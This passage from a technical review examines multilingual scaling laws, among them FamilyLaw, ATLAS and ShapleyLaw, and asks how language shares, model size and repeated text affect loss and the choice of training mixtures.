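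The effect of model size is less clear. When the team refitted the two exponents for models with 102 and 317 million parameters, the overfitting exponent rose from 1.21 to 2.41 and 3.43, and they concluded that larger models overfit more. At shares below 85%, however, 1.18 × p is less than 1, so a higher exponent makes the overfitting term smaller. With 260,000 pairs, the published constants would raise the best share from 34% to about 52% in the largest model. The Hindi scores above suggest the opposite and support the team's conclusion better than its formula does. The capacity exponent also rose, from 0.20 to 0.27, but this is weak evidence against the constant exponent found with abundant data, because the team kept the 0.07 fixed and any effect of size had to appear in the exponents.

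### Calculating the best shares

To choose a mixture, a developer gives each language pair an importance r and finds the shares, adding up to one, that minimise

r_1 × L_1(p_1, U_1) + r_2 × L_2(p_2, U_2) + …

The developer does not need to know the constants M, because they do not depend on the shares. At the best mixture, moving a small amount of share from one pair to another does not lower the total.

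When German has 4.6 million sentence pairs, Hindi has 260,000, and the two languages are weighted equally, the published constants give Hindi about 28% of the training mixture. A model trained on this mixture averaged 23.7 BLEU, compared with 23.4 for the best of the five temperatures the team tried (1, 2, 5, 10 and 100). But with only two language pairs, any share between natural and uniform corresponds to some temperature, and 28% corresponds to about 3. The gain therefore comes from trying a value that the search had skipped. With four language pairs, where the law can produce mixtures that no temperature can, the advantage was only 0.1 BLEU.

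The team says the method needs as little as a fifth of the training that a temperature search does. That figure excludes the runs used to fit the law, in which one language pair's share ranged from 10% to 90%. The method therefore saves training only for a developer who reuses the constants many times.

### Changing the shares during training

All these mixtures stay fixed throughout training, which is a problem when the model starts to overfit a small language long before it has finished learning a large one. Choi, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning*, split training into two phases. They trained a model on English to French for 400,000 steps, then on a mixture of French and Romanian for 50,000. French had 41 million sentence pairs and Romanian 610,000. The model reached a lower loss on Romanian than with any fixed mixture,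 even though it saw fewer Romanian examples.

They traced the improvement to two causes. The first phase gave Romanian a better starting point, and the second phase was short enough to raise Romanian's share from 40% to 50% without overfitting. Neither restarting the learning-rate schedule halfway through an ordinary run nor using stronger regularisation produced the same gain. Training on Romanian alone in the second phase made the model forget French and was worse for Romanian too. Hindi also benefited from starting with French, though the two languages are only distantly related. When the second language was Chinese, with 26 million pairs, the first phase brought no improvement, which fits the idea that the method works by limiting overfitting. A 13-billion-parameter model pretrained on five languages showed similar gains for the three with the least text.

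Other teams have timed the change by watching for overfitting. *Fixing MoE Over-Fitting on Low-Resource Languages in Multilingual Machine Translation* (2022) records how many steps each language pair takes to reach its best validation score in a trial run, then adds the pair to the main run with about that many steps left. With a similar schedule, *No Language Left Behind* (2022) reports gains of 0.6 to 0.8 points on chrF++, a character-overlap score, for translation from English into low-resource languages. It found no significant gain for translation into English, and suggests that those pairs were not overfitting. Chen and colleagues, however, saw more overfitting when translating into English than out of it, so the direction of translation alone does not determine whether a pair overfits.

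Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, reached the opposite conclusion about order. They trained at T = 5 first and then at T = 1, so small languages had their largest shares at the beginning. On a set of translation pairs out of English, this schedule scored 32.4 BLEU on the low-resource languages and 28.1 on the high-resource ones. Their version of the two-phase method of Choi and colleagues scored 32.3 and 26.7, so the two schedules differed mainly on the high-resource languages. Both limit how long a small language has a large share of the data, and that seems to matter more for the small language than whether this period comes early or late.

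The same work also shows where sampling a language pair more often stops being equivalent to giving its loss a larger weight. Sampling more often makes updates less variable, so models learn a small language faster than they do with a larger loss weight, but also overfit it sooner.

### What newer translation models add

Most recent systems start from a model pretrained on ordinary text, so a language has one share in pretraining and another in the translation data. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on one or two languages and then trained them to translate. Pretraining helped most when translation data was scarce and hardly at all when it was abundant. To describe how well the pretraining text suits a task, they combine the shares of the source and target languages:

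score = p_source × p_target + 0.7 × p_source + 0.8 × p_target

Pretraining data split equally between English and the output language scores 1, English alone scores 0.7, and the output language alone scores 0.8. For English to German, pretraining only on German worked almost as well as the equal split, and pretraining only on English was much worse. The paper's scaling law does not include this score, and it needs new constants for each mixture. Loss was also an unreliable measure of translation quality. For English to French, more pretraining without any French sometimes lowered BLEU while the loss kept improving.

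Shang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation*, extended the pretraining of Google's Gemma 3 models on 46 languages. They gave every language the same number of tokens, up to about 3 billion, and filled gaps in the translation data with ordinary text. More data helped at every model size, with diminishing returns, especially for larger models. Because every language had an equal share, these experiments did not test the effect of changing the shares.

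The advantage of translating into English is less certain in these systems. Zheng, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Conflict and Synergy in Post-training for LLM-based Multilingual Machine Translation*, fine-tuned language models on about 4,000 examples per language. They found interference between languages when translating into English and transfer when translating out of it. For one group of languages, a shared 13-billion-parameter model scored 79.0 into English on COMET, a learned measure of quality, while separately tuned models scored 88.9. The team suspects that the lack of a separate encoder causes the interference. But fine-tuning is a short final stage, so these results are little evidence of how a model divides its capacity over a full training run. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, still find low-resource languages easier to translate from than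 into. Their system gives usable translations from about 1,600 languages but into only about 1,200.

### What remains of effective model size

A dedicated model is a poor basis for comparison when a language has little text. In the Hindi table, the dedicated models get worse as they grow and never score above 6.5, while shared models reach 15.9. If no dedicated model of any size can match the shared one, N_eff is undefined.

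The idea of a capacity fraction can survive if the law also accounts for text. Suppose that a language keeps a fraction f of the model, and that transfer makes its own text worth g times as much. Adapting the standard law, with U again the amount of distinct text, the shared model's loss minus the dedicated model's is

A/N^α × (f^(−α) − 1) − B/U^β × (1 − g^(−β))

The first part, the penalty for sharing the model, shrinks as N grows, while the second, the benefit of the other languages' text, does not. A large enough shared model therefore outperforms a monolingual one even if f never changes. If α and β are about equal, the break-even point at a given share depends only on the ratio of N to U, which matches what Shaham and colleagues found for Spanish.

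This formula is a sketch that nobody has fitted to these experiments, and it leaves out overfitting. It suggests that f(p) can still describe how a language with little text competes for model capacity. Predicting the language's loss also requires knowing the amount of distinct text and the number of passes over it.

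## How does a language family's share enter the loss in pretraining?

He et al., at the University of Illinois and Microsoft, studied how language shares affect the loss in general pretraining, where a model learns to predict running text. They trained over 100 models, each with 85 million, 397 million, 810 million or 1.2 billion parameters (excluding embeddings), on 25 to 100 billion tokens of web text in up to 23 languages.

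With 23 languages, 22 shares can vary independently, and no team can train enough models to cover all the combinations, so He and colleagues grouped the languages into five families and asked how each family's loss depends on its own share. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) later named the result FamilyLaw in *ShapleyLaw*.

| Family | Languages | Available text (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Germanic | English, German, Dutch, Danish | 1,463 |
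| Romance | Spanish, French, Italian, Romanian, Catalan | 137 |
| Slavic | Russian, Ukrainian, Slovak, Serbian, Croatian | 127 |
| Sino-Tibetan | Chinese | 67 |
| Indic | Hindi, Bengali, Nepali, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam | 41 |

Within each family, the team sampled languages at a temperature of 2 and capped English at half of the Germanic text. From here on, p is the share of a whole family, and a single language's share can be much smaller. If Indic makes up 7.9% of the training tokens, Marathi makes up about 0.7%.

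Not all of the families are linguistic families. Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam are grouped with Hindi, but they are Dravidian languages, unrelated to it by descent. Germanic, Romance and Slavic are treated as separate families, but they are branches of a single one, Indo-European. The method requires that training on one language mainly helps with others in the same group, and that each group has plenty of text. He et al. note that other groupings, such as by shared vocabulary, would also work if they met those conditions.

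### Do the other families matter?

The law assumes that a family's loss depends on its own share of the training mixture, not on which other families make up the rest. To test this, the team trained models on Romance, Indic and Slavic text, holding Romance at 20% or 50% and varying the split between the other two. The Romance loss barely changed at either share. At 20%, it followed almost the same path throughout training whether Indic made up 20%, 40% or 60% of the mixture. Three more experiments, which fixed the share of Romance, Germanic and Chinese in turn, gave the same result.

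For contrast, the team split the Indic languages into two groups and treated each as a family. With the first group's share fixed, its loss fell as the second group's share rose, so the method can detect transfer when it is large. But each Indic language has only 2 to 13 billion tokens, and languages with little text have more to gain from other languages, so scarcity, as well as relatedness, may contribute to the contrast.

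These experiments also don't fully test the hypothesis. When Romance stays at 20% of the data, the other families always make up 80%. If Indic and Slavic text each helped Romance by the same amount, trading one for the other would leave the Romance loss unchanged, and the experiments wouldn't detect the help. They therefore support the claim that other families are interchangeable, which is weaker than the claim that they have no effect. A law based on p alone needs only the weaker claim, but even that fails for some families. Cao and colleagues found that Japanese text lowered the loss on Chinese much more than Spanish text did.

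### The law and its constants

Suppose first that model size and total tokens are fixed. He and colleagues describe a family's loss as

L = L* × p^(−γ)

where L* is the loss of a model trained only on that family and γ is a fitted constant. Halving the share multiplies the loss by 2^γ, whatever the share was before.

The constants come from training 397-million-parameter models with each family at shares of 25, 37.5, 62.5, 87.5 and 100%. If families do not affect one another, a model trained on 37.5% Romance and 62.5% Germanic gives a usable measurement for both. Using mixed models this way cut the number of runs from 25 to 15. The fitted curves accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in each family's loss, though each curve has two constants and was fitted to only five points.

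The next question was whether γ changes with scale. On logarithmic axes, the loss plotted against the share is a straight line with slope −γ, and the lines for different model sizes and token counts were nearly parallel. For Indic, the separate fits gave 0.15, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.14 from the smallest model to the largest. For Slavic, they gave 0.09 every time. The team therefore kept γ constant and replaced L* with the standard law:

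L = (E + A/N^α + B/D^β) × p^(−γ)

Each family has its own six constants. The table gives L* and γ from the 397-million-parameter models trained on 50 billion tokens. The last three columns compare predictions with measurements at a share of 20%, slightly below the range used for fitting. They show the loss divided by that of a model of the same size trained only on the family. The predictions come from γ, and the measurements come from models trained on all five families in equal shares.

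| Family | L* | γ | Predicted ratio at 20% | Measured, 85 million | Measured, 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic | 2.829 | 0.068 | 1.116 | 1.142 | 1.134 |
| Romance | 2.186 | 0.080 | 1.137 | 1.145 | 1.142 |
| Slavic | 1.314 | 0.094 | 1.163 | 1.180 | 1.180 |
| Sino-Tibetan | 1.557 | 0.109 | 1.192 | 1.183 | 1.216 |
| Indic | 0.635 | 0.131 | 1.235 | 1.261 | 1.273 |

Nine of the ten measured ratios are higher than predicted, but none by more than 0.04, which is a good result for a law fitted mostly to mixtures of two families.

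When its share shrinks, Indic has the largest relative increase in loss but the smallest absolute increase, because its loss is so low to begin with. Going from 100% to 50% adds 0.06 to the Indic loss and 0.14 to the Germanic loss. He and colleagues attribute the different levels of loss to the tokenizer, whose vocabulary covers some languages much better than others. A tokenizer that cuts Indic words into many small pieces makes each piece easy to predict, so loss per token is not comparable between families. Shares measured in tokens are not strictly comparable either, since the same number of tokens holds less Indic text.

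### What happens at 7.9%?

After the cap on English, Indic had 7.9% of all the available text, so that was its share when the team sampled families in proportion to their size. The predicted penalty is

0.079^(−0.131) = 1.39

or a loss 39% higher than that of a model trained only on Indic text. The measured ratio was 1.407 for the model with 85 million parameters and 1.405 for the one with 1.2 billion. This is the best evidence for the law outside its fitted range, because 7.9% is less than a third of the smallest share used to estimate γ. It is also a single family at a single share.

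The team's main check on the full law provides little evidence about small shares. They fitted the law to the highest 80% of the losses and used it to predict the lowest 20%. Low losses come from large models, long training and large shares, so the models held back were mostly those where the family made up a large share of the mixture. The law also didn't carry over well to another set of models. When Longpre and colleagues refitted it to their own training runs, it had an R² of 0.67 overall and −0.65 on the largest models they had held back, which is worse than predicting the average loss.

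The formula must fail when a family's share p is very small. As p approaches zero, p^(−γ) grows without limit, but a model that has never seen a Germanic language still has a finite loss on English, which should be lower if the model has trained on some French. He et al. acknowledge this and add that the law may need a term for overfitting when training data is scarce. They expect scarcity to be less of a problem for families than for single languages, because a family pools the text of its members.

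### The effective model size implied by the law

He and colleagues do not calculate an effective model size, but their law implies one. Take a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, in which a family has share p. Its effective size N_eff is the size of a model trained on D tokens of that family alone that reaches the same loss:

E + A/N_eff^α + B/D^β = (E + A/N^α + B/D^β) × p^(−γ)

Moving E and the data term to the right-hand side gives

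A/N_eff^α = p^(−γ) × A/N^α + (p^(−γ) − 1) × (E + B/D^β)

In the translation law of Fernandes and colleagues, only the first term on the right is present, so N_eff is a constant fraction of N. In FamilyLaw, the share multiplies everything, including the irreducible loss, and the second term does not shrink as N grows. Even an infinitely large model therefore has a finite effective size:

ceiling = (A / ((p^(−γ) − 1) × (E + B/D^β)))^(1/α)

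The table works this out for 50 billion training tokens and a 25% share, using the constants from the team's joint fit (in which γ is 0.078 for Romance and 0.140 for Indic). The sizes are calculated from the law rather than measured.

| Actual size | Effective size, Romance | Fraction | Effective size, Indic | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 26 million | 31% | 12 million | 14% |
| 397 million | 94 million | 24% | 42 million | 10% |
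| 1.2 billion | 222 million | 18% | 97 million | 8% |
| No limit | 107 billion | 0% | 113 billion | 0% |

For Romance, the smallest model's effective size is about the fraction of its actual size that the translation law would give at this share, and the largest model's fraction is clearly lower. For Indic, even the smallest model has only about half the fraction the law would give. A model with 100 billion parameters would have an effective size of only about 4 billion for Romance, far below the ceiling. The ceiling's exact value is also unreliable, because the calculation raises a small difference to a power of more than four. If p^(−γ) − 1 were 10% larger, the Romance ceiling would fall by about a third.

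The Indic results suggest that the ceiling is more than a by-product of a convenient formula. If the share affected only the model-size term, as in translation, the penalty would fade as that term shrank, and the ratio of 1.407 at 85 million parameters would have dropped to about 1.30 at 1.2 billion. Instead, it was 1.405. Over this range, then, multiplying the whole loss by a factor that depends on the share describes pretraining better. The law also implies that the relative penalty is the same at every model size, which these results don't establish for much larger models.

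He and colleagues also object that the translation law needs a new constant for every share, and so can't predict untested mixtures. That is true of its basic form, but Fernandes and colleagues also fitted a curve for f(p), which gives values for shares between the tested ones.

### Less capacity or less text?

Part of the disagreement comes from the amount of data, which was never scarce in the translation experiments. In FamilyLaw, D is the total number of tokens from all the families, so a family with a smaller share also has less text. The increase in loss described by p^(−γ) therefore includes the effects of both the smaller share and the smaller amount of text.

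The fitted law gives a way to separate them. Take a model trained on 100 billion tokens, 25% of them Romance. The law can also predict the loss of a model trained on 25 billion tokens of Romance and nothing else, which has the same amount of Romance text as the mixed model. For 85 million parameters, the calculation gives:

| Training data | Predicted Romance loss |
|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens, all Romance | 2.38 |
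| 25 billion tokens, all Romance | 2.57 |
| 100 billion tokens, 25% Romance | 2.65 |

The mixture raises the Romance loss by 0.27. Having less Romance text accounts for 0.20 of that, or 72%. The remaining 0.08 comes from sharing the model with the other families, net of any benefit from training on their text. By the same calculation, having less text accounts for 70% of the increase for Germanic, 63% for Slavic, 56% for Indic and 44% for Chinese.

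Effective size depends just as much on the comparison model. The mixed model has an effective size of 27 million parameters when compared with the model trained on 100 billion Romance tokens, and 60 million, or 70% of its actual size, when compared with the one trained on 25 billion. The second figure is closer to capacity as the translation experiments measure it, and it is far above the roughly 30% that a language pair keeps there at a similar share. The first figure matters more to a developer with a fixed training budget, because a smaller share then means less text from that language family.

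Missing text also helps explain why the penalty does not shrink as models grow. In the standard scaling law, the data term does not depend on the parameter count N, so a larger model cannot make up for missing text. A ratio that stays constant from 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters is therefore compatible with a capacity fraction that stays constant or even rises.

These percentages are rough because they rely on B and β, which the team estimated from only three training lengths, and the fit did not separate the terms well. It put the irreducible loss E at 0.001 for Slavic and Indic, which implausibly implies that a large enough model with enough text could predict Hindi or Russian almost perfectly. For these two families, the "ceiling" in the earlier formula therefore comes almost entirely from the data term and would nearly disappear with unlimited text, whereas for Romance, with a fitted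 E of 1.303, it would remain. The Indic baseline is also weaker than it would be with fresh text, because a model trained only on Indic for 50 billion tokens has to repeat some of the 41 billion available.

### Which mixture does the law recommend?

Each family's loss depends only on its own share, so the best mixture is easy to calculate. The developer gives each family a weight w, then finds the shares p, adding up to one, that minimise the sum of w × L* × p^(−γ) over all families.

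At the best mixture, moving a little share from one family to another must leave the total unchanged. So the rate at which the weighted loss falls as the share rises has to be the same for every family:

w × L* × γ × p^(−(1+γ)) = λ

where λ is a common constant. All the values of γ are below 0.15, so p^(−(1+γ)) is close to 1/p. Replacing it with 1/p and solving for the share gives

p ≈ w × L* × γ / λ

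The best shares are therefore roughly proportional to w × L* × γ, and dividing each product by the sum over all families makes the shares add up to one.

He et al. tried two sets of weights. With equal weights, families with a high loss per token get the most text, and that loss depends heavily on the tokenizer. Setting w = 1/L* removes this effect by measuring each family's loss relative to its own single-family loss. L* then cancels, so each family's share is proportional to its γ. The five values of γ sum to 0.482 and Indic's is 0.131, so Indic should get 0.131/0.482, or 27%. The table compares these approximate shares with the mixtures the team trained, which they found numerically using the 85-million-parameter models.

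| Family | γ divided by the sum | Trained mixture, w = 1/L* | Trained mixture, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic | 14.1% | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| Romance | 16.6% | 16.6% | 24.6% |
| Slavic | 19.5% | 18.9% | 18.0% |
| Sino-Tibetan | 22.6% | 22.0% | 21.8% |
| Indic | 27.2% | 29.8% | 12.4% |

The small difference for Indic probably arises because its exponent was 0.15 in the smallest models. The choice of weights has a much larger effect, more than doubling the Indic share.

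In the normalised case, the best shares do not depend on model size or training length, because γ does not. A developer could therefore find the best mixture with 85-million-parameter models, at about 256 GPU hours for a run of 50 billion tokens, and use that mixture for a much larger model. The team tested this at 1.2 billion parameters. The totals below add up the five normalised losses, so a model that matched all five single-family models would score 5.

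| Mixture | 85 million | 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to available text | 6.017 | 5.982 |
| Temperature 2 | 5.950 | 5.970 |
| Uniform | 5.912 | 5.946 |
| Recommended by the law | 5.895 | 5.904 |

The recommended mixture had the lowest total loss at both model sizes, but only by a small margin. It beat uniform sampling by 0.017, or 0.3%, at 85 million parameters and by 0.7% at 1.2 billion. The scaling law also predicts a small improvement. With the exponents from the 397-million-parameter models, the predicted total loss is 5.843 for uniform shares and 5.826 for the recommended ones, a difference of 0.017. The difference is small because, near the best mixture, increasing one family's share lowers its loss by almost exactly as much as it raises the combined loss of the others.

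That agreement is partly luck. Cutting Germanic from 20% to 12.7% should have raised its normalised loss by 0.035, but in the 85-million-parameter models it rose by only 0.003, an error nearly twice the whole gain. In the equal-weight comparison at 1.2 billion parameters, the Slavic loss fell from 1.437 to 1.421 when the Slavic share dropped from 20% to 18.2%. No law in which a family's loss depends only on its own share can produce that, so either the other families had some effect or the losses vary by chance from run to run. The comparison gives one result per mixture and no error ranges, so a lead of 0.017 is weak evidence that the recommended mixture is better than an even split.

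With equal weights, the mixture's advantage depends more on the baseline. At 1.2 billion parameters, the mixture found with the small models scored 9.104, against 9.236 for uniform sampling and 9.108 for sampling in proportion to the available text. A mixture fitted directly to the 1.2-billion-parameter models scored 9.101, so choosing the shares with small models worked almost as well.

In a separate test on ten languages, Cao and colleagues found that FamilyLaw's mixture did slightly worse than uniform sampling. But they added up the losses of individual languages, while FamilyLaw balances whole families and uses temperature sampling to split the data within each family.

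## Can a law account for how individual languages help each other?

FamilyLaw ignores which other languages are in the mixture, so it cannot predict that Japanese text helps a model with Chinese much more than Spanish text does. Two newer laws give the other languages their own weights. ATLAS converts their text into an equivalent amount of target-language text. ShapleyLaw keeps FamilyLaw's formula but replaces the share with a weighted sum of all the shares.

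### Counting other text as data

Longpre and colleagues start from the standard law and replace the number of training tokens with an effective amount of data, D_eff:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_eff^β

D_eff = S(D_t) + τ_1 × S(D_1) + τ_2 × S(D_2) + τ_3 × S(D_3) + τ_other × S(D_other)

D_t is the number of tokens in the target language, D_1 to D_3 are the token counts for three helper languages, and D_other is the count for everything else. Each τ is a fitted weight. A token of that text counts as much as a token of the target language when τ = 1 and adds nothing when τ = 0.

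The function S discounts repeated text. If a language has U distinct tokens, S(D) is simply D until the model has seen all of them once. After that,

S(D) = U × (1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ)

where λ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. However long training lasts, the text never counts for more than U × (1 + 1/λ).

In an example with invented values, the target language has 2 billion distinct tokens and the whole training run is 100 billion tokens long. One helper language supplies 10 billion tokens with a weight of 0.2, the remaining text has a weight of 0.05, and λ is 0.25. At a share of 8%, the model makes four passes over the target text, which count as 2 × (1 + (1 − e^(−0.75)) / 0.25), or 6.2 billion tokens. The table repeats the calculation for other shares, with amounts in billions of tokens. The last row shows a model trained only on the target language.

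| Target share | Passes | Target text | Helper text | Other text | D_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 8% | 4 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 12.3 |
| 20% | 10 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 14.7 |
| 40% | 20 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 14.4 |
| 100% | 50 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |

Raising the target language's share from 2% to 20% increases D_eff by three quarters, which would cut the data term by about 18% if β had its Chinchilla value. Above about 26%, a larger share hurts, because each extra target token is a repeat that adds little and displaces a new token from other data. The mixture also does better than training on the target language alone, so ATLAS can describe a low-resource language that gains from multilingual training.

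The turning point follows from the formula. One more target token adds e^(−λ(passes − 1)) to the effective data, and the token it displaces would have added τ_other. The two are equal when

passes = 1 + ln(1/τ_other) / λ

or 13 passes in the example. Neither the length of training nor the size of the model appears in this expression, which is probably too simple. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained over 2,000 models with 101 to 805 million parameters, many of them on a small corpus of German, French or Swahili mixed with plentiful English. The best number of passes rose with the length of training and was lower for larger models. Their law also adds up discounted target text and fresh text from the other source, but it includes a separate penalty proportional to the target share, which makes the best number of passes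 depend on the training budget.

### How well does ATLAS predict new runs?

Longpre and colleagues ran 774 experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They tested the law several times, each time fitting it to some of the results and predicting the loss for the rest. They withheld a random fifth of the measurements in one test and the largest models in another. In a third test, they fitted the law only to runs on one language, two languages or a mixture of 420 languages, and predicted the loss for every other mixture. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average loss.

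| Law | Random fifth | Largest models | Unseen mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.64 | −0.99 | 0.61 |
| FamilyLaw | 0.67 | −0.65 | 0.70 |
| ATLAS, target text only | 0.70 | −0.75 | 0.64 |
| ATLAS, with other text as one pool | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| ATLAS, with three helpers as well | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Most of the improvement comes from simply including the text in other languages. French makes up 1.42% of the tokens in the 420-language mixture, so a model trained on this mixture processes 69 billion tokens of other languages for every 1 billion tokens of French. A law that counts only the French tokens treats this model like one trained on 1 billion tokens of French alone.

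The helper languages matter only for unseen mixtures, where they raise R² from 0.66 to 0.82. Without them, ATLAS does slightly worse than FamilyLaw on these mixtures. The three helpers are the languages that appeared most often alongside the target language in the experiments, so they are not necessarily the most useful ones. The team considered choosing languages that were likely to help, but this gave worse results. The gain may therefore come partly from giving separate weights to the largest blocks of text.

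These experiments also had little variation in shares within a mixture. Every language had an equal share in the two-language models and in the mixtures of 4 to 50 languages. Only the 420-language mixture was uneven, with 5% English and at most 1.42% of any other language. A language's share therefore depended almost entirely on the number of languages, and predicting the withheld mixtures did not require predicting what happens when one language gets 30% of the text and another 3%.

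Dag and colleagues independently tested several laws by refitting them to 64 model configurations trained on 1, 12, 50 or 200 languages. Some were mixture-of-experts models, which use only one of several alternative blocks of parameters for each token. When the team withheld the 200-language models from the fit, the typical prediction error was 1.54 for their adaptation of FamilyLaw and 0.10 for ATLAS. But the Chinchilla law also had an error of 0.10 when they gave it target-language tokens instead of total tokens. ATLAS's weights for other text therefore brought almost no benefit, perhaps because four mixtures built with one sampling rule provide little variation for those weights to capture.

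Their own law, which includes the number of languages but not which languages they are, had an error of 0.045. Adding information about language families and scripts to a version of the law without repetition lowered its average error by less than 2%. The law also predicted losses for two 12-language mixtures it had not been fitted to, with an error 74% lower than that of the best older law in that test. The test covered seven languages, including English, Chinese and Russian, all of which have abundant text and presumably depend little on the other languages in the mixture.

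### Crediting each language with its contribution

Cao and colleagues measure how much languages help each other before fitting any law. They use the Shapley value from game theory, which divides the proceeds of a joint project among the people who worked on it. Each person receives the amount they add to the proceeds when they join, averaged over every order in which the group could have formed. Here the participants are languages, and the proceeds are the reduction in loss on one target language.

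Suppose, with invented numbers, that training on Chinese alone lowers the Chinese loss by 6.0, training on Japanese alone lowers it by 4.0, and training on both lowers it by 6.4. Japanese contributes 4.0 if it is added first and 0.4 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.2. Chinese contributes 6.0 if added first and 2.4 if added second, so its Shapley value is 4.2. The two values add up to the total reduction of 6.4.

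The team then converts each value into a weight between 0 and 1:

φ_ij = e^(value of language i for target j − largest value for target j)

The target language normally has the largest value, so its own weight is 1. In the example, Japanese has a weight of e^(−2.0), or 0.14. The weights and the shares combine into

Θ_j = Σ p_i × φ_ij

and the loss on language j is

L_j = (E + A/N^α + B/D^β) × Θ_j^(−γ)

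If every other language had a weight of zero, Θ would equal p and the law would be the same as FamilyLaw for a single language. With positive weights, the predicted loss stays finite even when the target language's share is zero, which fixes one of FamilyLaw's faults.

If Chinese makes up 5% of a mixture and Japanese the other 95%, Θ is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.14, or about 0.18. If Spanish replaces Japanese, with an invented weight of 0.05 instead of 0.14, Θ is about 0.10. At γ = 0.1, close to FamilyLaw's value for Chinese, the loss on Chinese would be about 6% lower with Japanese than with Spanish.

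Exact Shapley values take a lot of compute because they require a separate model for every combination of languages, or 127 models for seven languages. Cao and colleagues approximate them with a single training run. At each step, they compare the parameter change that a language's examples would produce with the change that would lower the loss on the target language. The language receives more credit the more closely the two changes agree, and its credits add up over the run. For seven languages, the approximate values had a correlation of 0.94 with the exact ones. Using them in the law made little difference for most languages, but the fitting error for French rose from 0.015 to 0.036. The exact weights changed little when the models grew from 50 to 243 million parameters, so a developer can measure them on a small model.

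To compare the law with FamilyLaw, the team trained models with 50 million parameters in which Chinese always made up 5% of the text and the split between Spanish and Japanese varied. ShapleyLaw had an R² of 0.931 on the Chinese loss. FamilyLaw gives the same prediction whenever the Chinese share is the same, so its R² was necessarily zero or below. The experiment shows that the companion languages matter, but it is a weaker test of the Shapley values. With the Chinese share fixed, Θ is a linear function of the Japanese share, so many formulas that predict a lower Chinese loss with more Japanese text would have fitted well.

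The check on larger models is more demanding. Cao and colleagues fitted the law to models with up to 1.46 billion parameters, then used it to predict the losses of four models with 3.2 billion parameters, trained on realistic mixtures such as that of the Common Crawl web archive. The normalised errors ranged from 0.004 for English to 0.018 for Korean. All these models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the check doesn't test whether the law holds for shorter or longer training.

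It is also unclear how the law behaves at very small shares. The team also tested it on 50 random mixtures, but left out those in which any language had 1.5 billion tokens or fewer, because training became unstable. In runs of 100 billion tokens, this excludes every random mixture in which a language has a share of 1.5% or less. Only a few of the realistic mixtures include smaller shares, down to 0.1% for Malay, even though a language's loss should be most sensitive to the other languages in the mixture when its share is small.

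### The same line in three places

The laws for translation, ATLAS and ShapleyLaw have more in common than their notation suggests. If no text repeats and all other languages have the same weight τ, the ATLAS formula gives

D_eff / D = p + τ × (1 − p)

and for two languages ShapleyLaw gives

Θ = p + φ × (1 − p)

Both are the straight line 1 − c1 × (1 − p) that Fernandes and colleagues used as their simpler version of f(p), with c1 equal to 1 − τ in one and 1 − φ in the other. The laws apply this line to different quantities, so they make different predictions about when the multilingual penalty disappears.

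| Law | What the line multiplies | Penalty with unlimited text | Penalty with an unlimited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation law | Model size | Remains | Disappears |
| ATLAS | Amount of text | Disappears | Remains |
| ShapleyLaw | The whole loss, through a power | Remains | Remains |

Under ATLAS, the effective fraction therefore depends on the length of training as well as the share. Setting the loss of the multilingual model equal to that of a single-language model trained on the same total number of tokens gives

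A/N_eff^α = A/N^α + B/D_eff^β − B/D^β

If the target language makes up 10% of the training data for a model with 1 billion parameters, and the other text has an invented weight of 0.1, D_eff is 19% of D. With the Chinchilla constants, the model's effective size is then 18% of its actual size after 20 billion tokens, 41% after 200 billion and 66% after 2 trillion.

In the translation experiments, a small share of the training data still raised the loss when text was abundant, which contradicts the limiting case. The main ATLAS formula cannot produce this result, because in that formula sharing a model never reduces its capacity for the target language. Longpre and colleagues model capacity in a separate law based on the number of languages.

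ShapleyLaw has the opposite problem. No weight is larger than 1, so Θ cannot be either, and the formula does not discount repeated text. As a result, for a given model size and total number of tokens, it never predicts that a mixture will beat training on the target language alone. That is reasonable for French or Chinese, but it rules out the gains that languages with little text often get from mixing.

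### Does the scaling exponent change after all?

Longpre and colleagues also fitted separate laws to single-language models and to models trained on the 420-language mixture. The results seem to conflict with the translation experiments, where the exponent was the same at every share. Each cell gives the fitted exponent and then the irreducible loss.

| Language | One language, own vocabulary | One language, multilingual vocabulary | 420 languages |
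|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.41, 0.67 | 0.63, 0.83 | 0.16, 0 |
| French | 0.64, 0.76 | 0.45, 0.66 | 0.19, 0 |
| Russian | 0.63, 0.82 | 0.49, 0.76 | 0.20, 0 |
| Chinese | 0.46, 1.08 | 0.49, 1.18 | 0.21, 0.39 |
| Hindi | 0.39, 0.52 | 0.43, 0.63 | 0.18, 0 |
| Swahili | 0.26, 0 | 0.30, 0 | 0.18, 0 |

The exponents range from 0.26 to 0.64 for models trained on one language with its own vocabulary and from 0.16 to 0.21 for models trained on 420 languages. This is not strong evidence that larger models help less in a broad mixture, because the irreducible losses also changed. They fell from 1.08 to 0.39 for Chinese and to an implausible zero for English, French, Russian and Hindi.

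In a fit, a lower exponent and a lower irreducible loss can offset each other. Suppose English in the broad mixture really had its single-language exponent of 0.41 and irreducible loss of 0.67. Starting from a loss of 1.10, doubling both the model and the data would lower it to 0.99. With an exponent of 0.16 and no irreducible loss, the same doubling would lower it to 0.98. Over a limited range of sizes, the two curves are hard to tell apart. Swahili suggests the same trade-off, since it has the lowest exponent and an irreducible loss of zero even in single-language training.

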